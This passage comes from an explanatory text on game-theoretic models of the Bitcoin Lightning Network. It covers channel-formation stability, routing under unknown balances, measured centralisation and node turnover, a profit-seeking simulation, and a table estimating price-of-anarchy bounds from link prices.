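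The result for the path also depends on who must agree to a new channel. A player at the end of the path would rather connect to someone farther in, but the two players share the cost of a channel, and the proof does not establish that the other player would accept. Pairwise stability would be the better test because it requires both players to agree to a new channel.

*Lightning Creation Games* offers approximation methods to help a newcomer with a fixed budget choose its channels. If the newcomer locks the same amount in every channel, a fast method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible result. If the newcomer can divide its money freely among channels, the guarantee falls to one fifth.

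Limited capital causes a further problem, because a channel works in only one direction once all its money is on one side. According to *A Mathematical Theory of Payment Channel Networks* (2026), rational pricing leads to this imbalance. If nodes move money to where it can earn the most in fees, some channel on a cycle ends up with all its money on one side unless the fee differences around the cycle cancel out. A route may then exist in the network but be unable to carry a payment.

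Senders cannot tell in advance whether a payment will go through, because nodes know the channels and their capacities but not the current balances (*Pricing for Routing and Flow-Control in Payment Channel Networks*, 2025). A sender can simply try the shortest route, remove the channel that fails, and try again. An evaluator who counts only the steps in a route will underestimate the usage cost, and frequent failed payments are a sign of this. One correction is to use the expected cost of a successful payment as the distance.

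The optimum also becomes uncertain. *Boosting Payment Channel Network Liquidity with Topology Optimization and Transaction Selection* (2025) studies how a planner can design a network that minimizes the joint cost of building channels and processing payments. Even for a single channel, deciding which payments to accept is NP-hard. Dividing by the cost of a star when a cheaper network exists makes the ratio too low.

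### What measurements of Lightning show

*Rational Economic Behaviours in the Bitcoin Lightning Network* (Carotti, Sguanci and Sidiropoulos, 2023) reports that Lightning had more than 14,000 nodes and about 70,900 channels in January 2023. That is about five channels per node, compared with just under one in a star. *Pricing for Routing and Flow-Control in Payment Channel Networks* reports more than 10,000 nodes and 40,000 channels by early 2025.

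Valko and Marx Gómez (2025), in *Topological and Temporal Stability Analysis of the Lightning Network*, examined 336 snapshots of the network from January 2019 to July 2023. They used a Gini index to measure how unevenly shortest routes are spread over the nodes. The index is 0 if all nodes carry the same number of routes and close to 1 if a single node carries them all. It stayed above 0.95 for most of the period.

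The index of 0.95 is not strong evidence for a star, because it would be the same if 700 of 14,000 nodes shared all the routes equally. Other measurements fit several connected hubs better than one. Bridges became more common relative to channels after 2020, as they would in a growing star. But the network's global efficiency fell, which indicates longer routes, while routes in a star never exceed two steps.

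More than 90 percent of the nodes usually remained from one snapshot to the next, and about 31 percent of those present in January 2019 were still there in July 2023. This persistence does not prove that the network is in equilibrium, since closing a channel costs money and some owners may not be looking for better ones.

Carotti and colleagues tested this with a simulation that started from the January 2023 network and covered the 1,000 nodes with the most capacity. In each round, every node changed one fee or one neighbour at random and kept the change only if its profit rose. Each round simulated 10,000 payments of 10,000 satoshis, which was then less than 5 dollars. (A satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin.)

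The average fee dropped at first and then rose when nodes could change only their fees, but competition pushed it down when they could change only their neighbours. The distribution of channels per node also drifted away from its starting pattern, and Carotti and colleagues conclude from this that the real network was not in equilibrium.

Their evidence that nodes were not maximizing profit is good. About 7 percent of the channel directions they examined charged no fee, and large nodes usually earned more after copying the channels of smaller, more successful ones. The drift is less convincing because nodes in the simulation can open and close channels for free, and changes that are profitable at a link price of zero may not be profitable at the real price. Repeating the simulation with blockchain fees would show how much of the drift remains.

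The set of players also keeps changing. In *Shared Channel Capacity and Node Lifetime*, Valko and Marx Gómez (2026) counted 35,481 different nodes between 2019 and 2023, more than twice as many as were online in January 2023. Nodes that stayed longer tended to have more capacity, mostly because they had more channels. A game with a fixed set of equal players leaves out this advantage, so an evaluator should also run simulations in which nodes join and leave.

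The biggest gap in the data is the number of payments, which Lightning keeps private. Without it, nobody can calculate α. Suppose a channel costs 1,000 satoshis over its lifetime, every intermediary charges 1 satoshi, and a node spreads its payments evenly over 14,000 others. If we ignore income from forwarding, the basic game gives these limits:

| Payments per node during a channel's lifetime | Link price α | Price of anarchy at most |
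|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 1,400 | 10,000 | 201 |
| 350 | 40,000 | 3.4 |

A node operator knows how many payments their node makes and could work out its α. Evaluating the whole network would require many operators to share these figures, at least as totals that do not reveal who paid whom.
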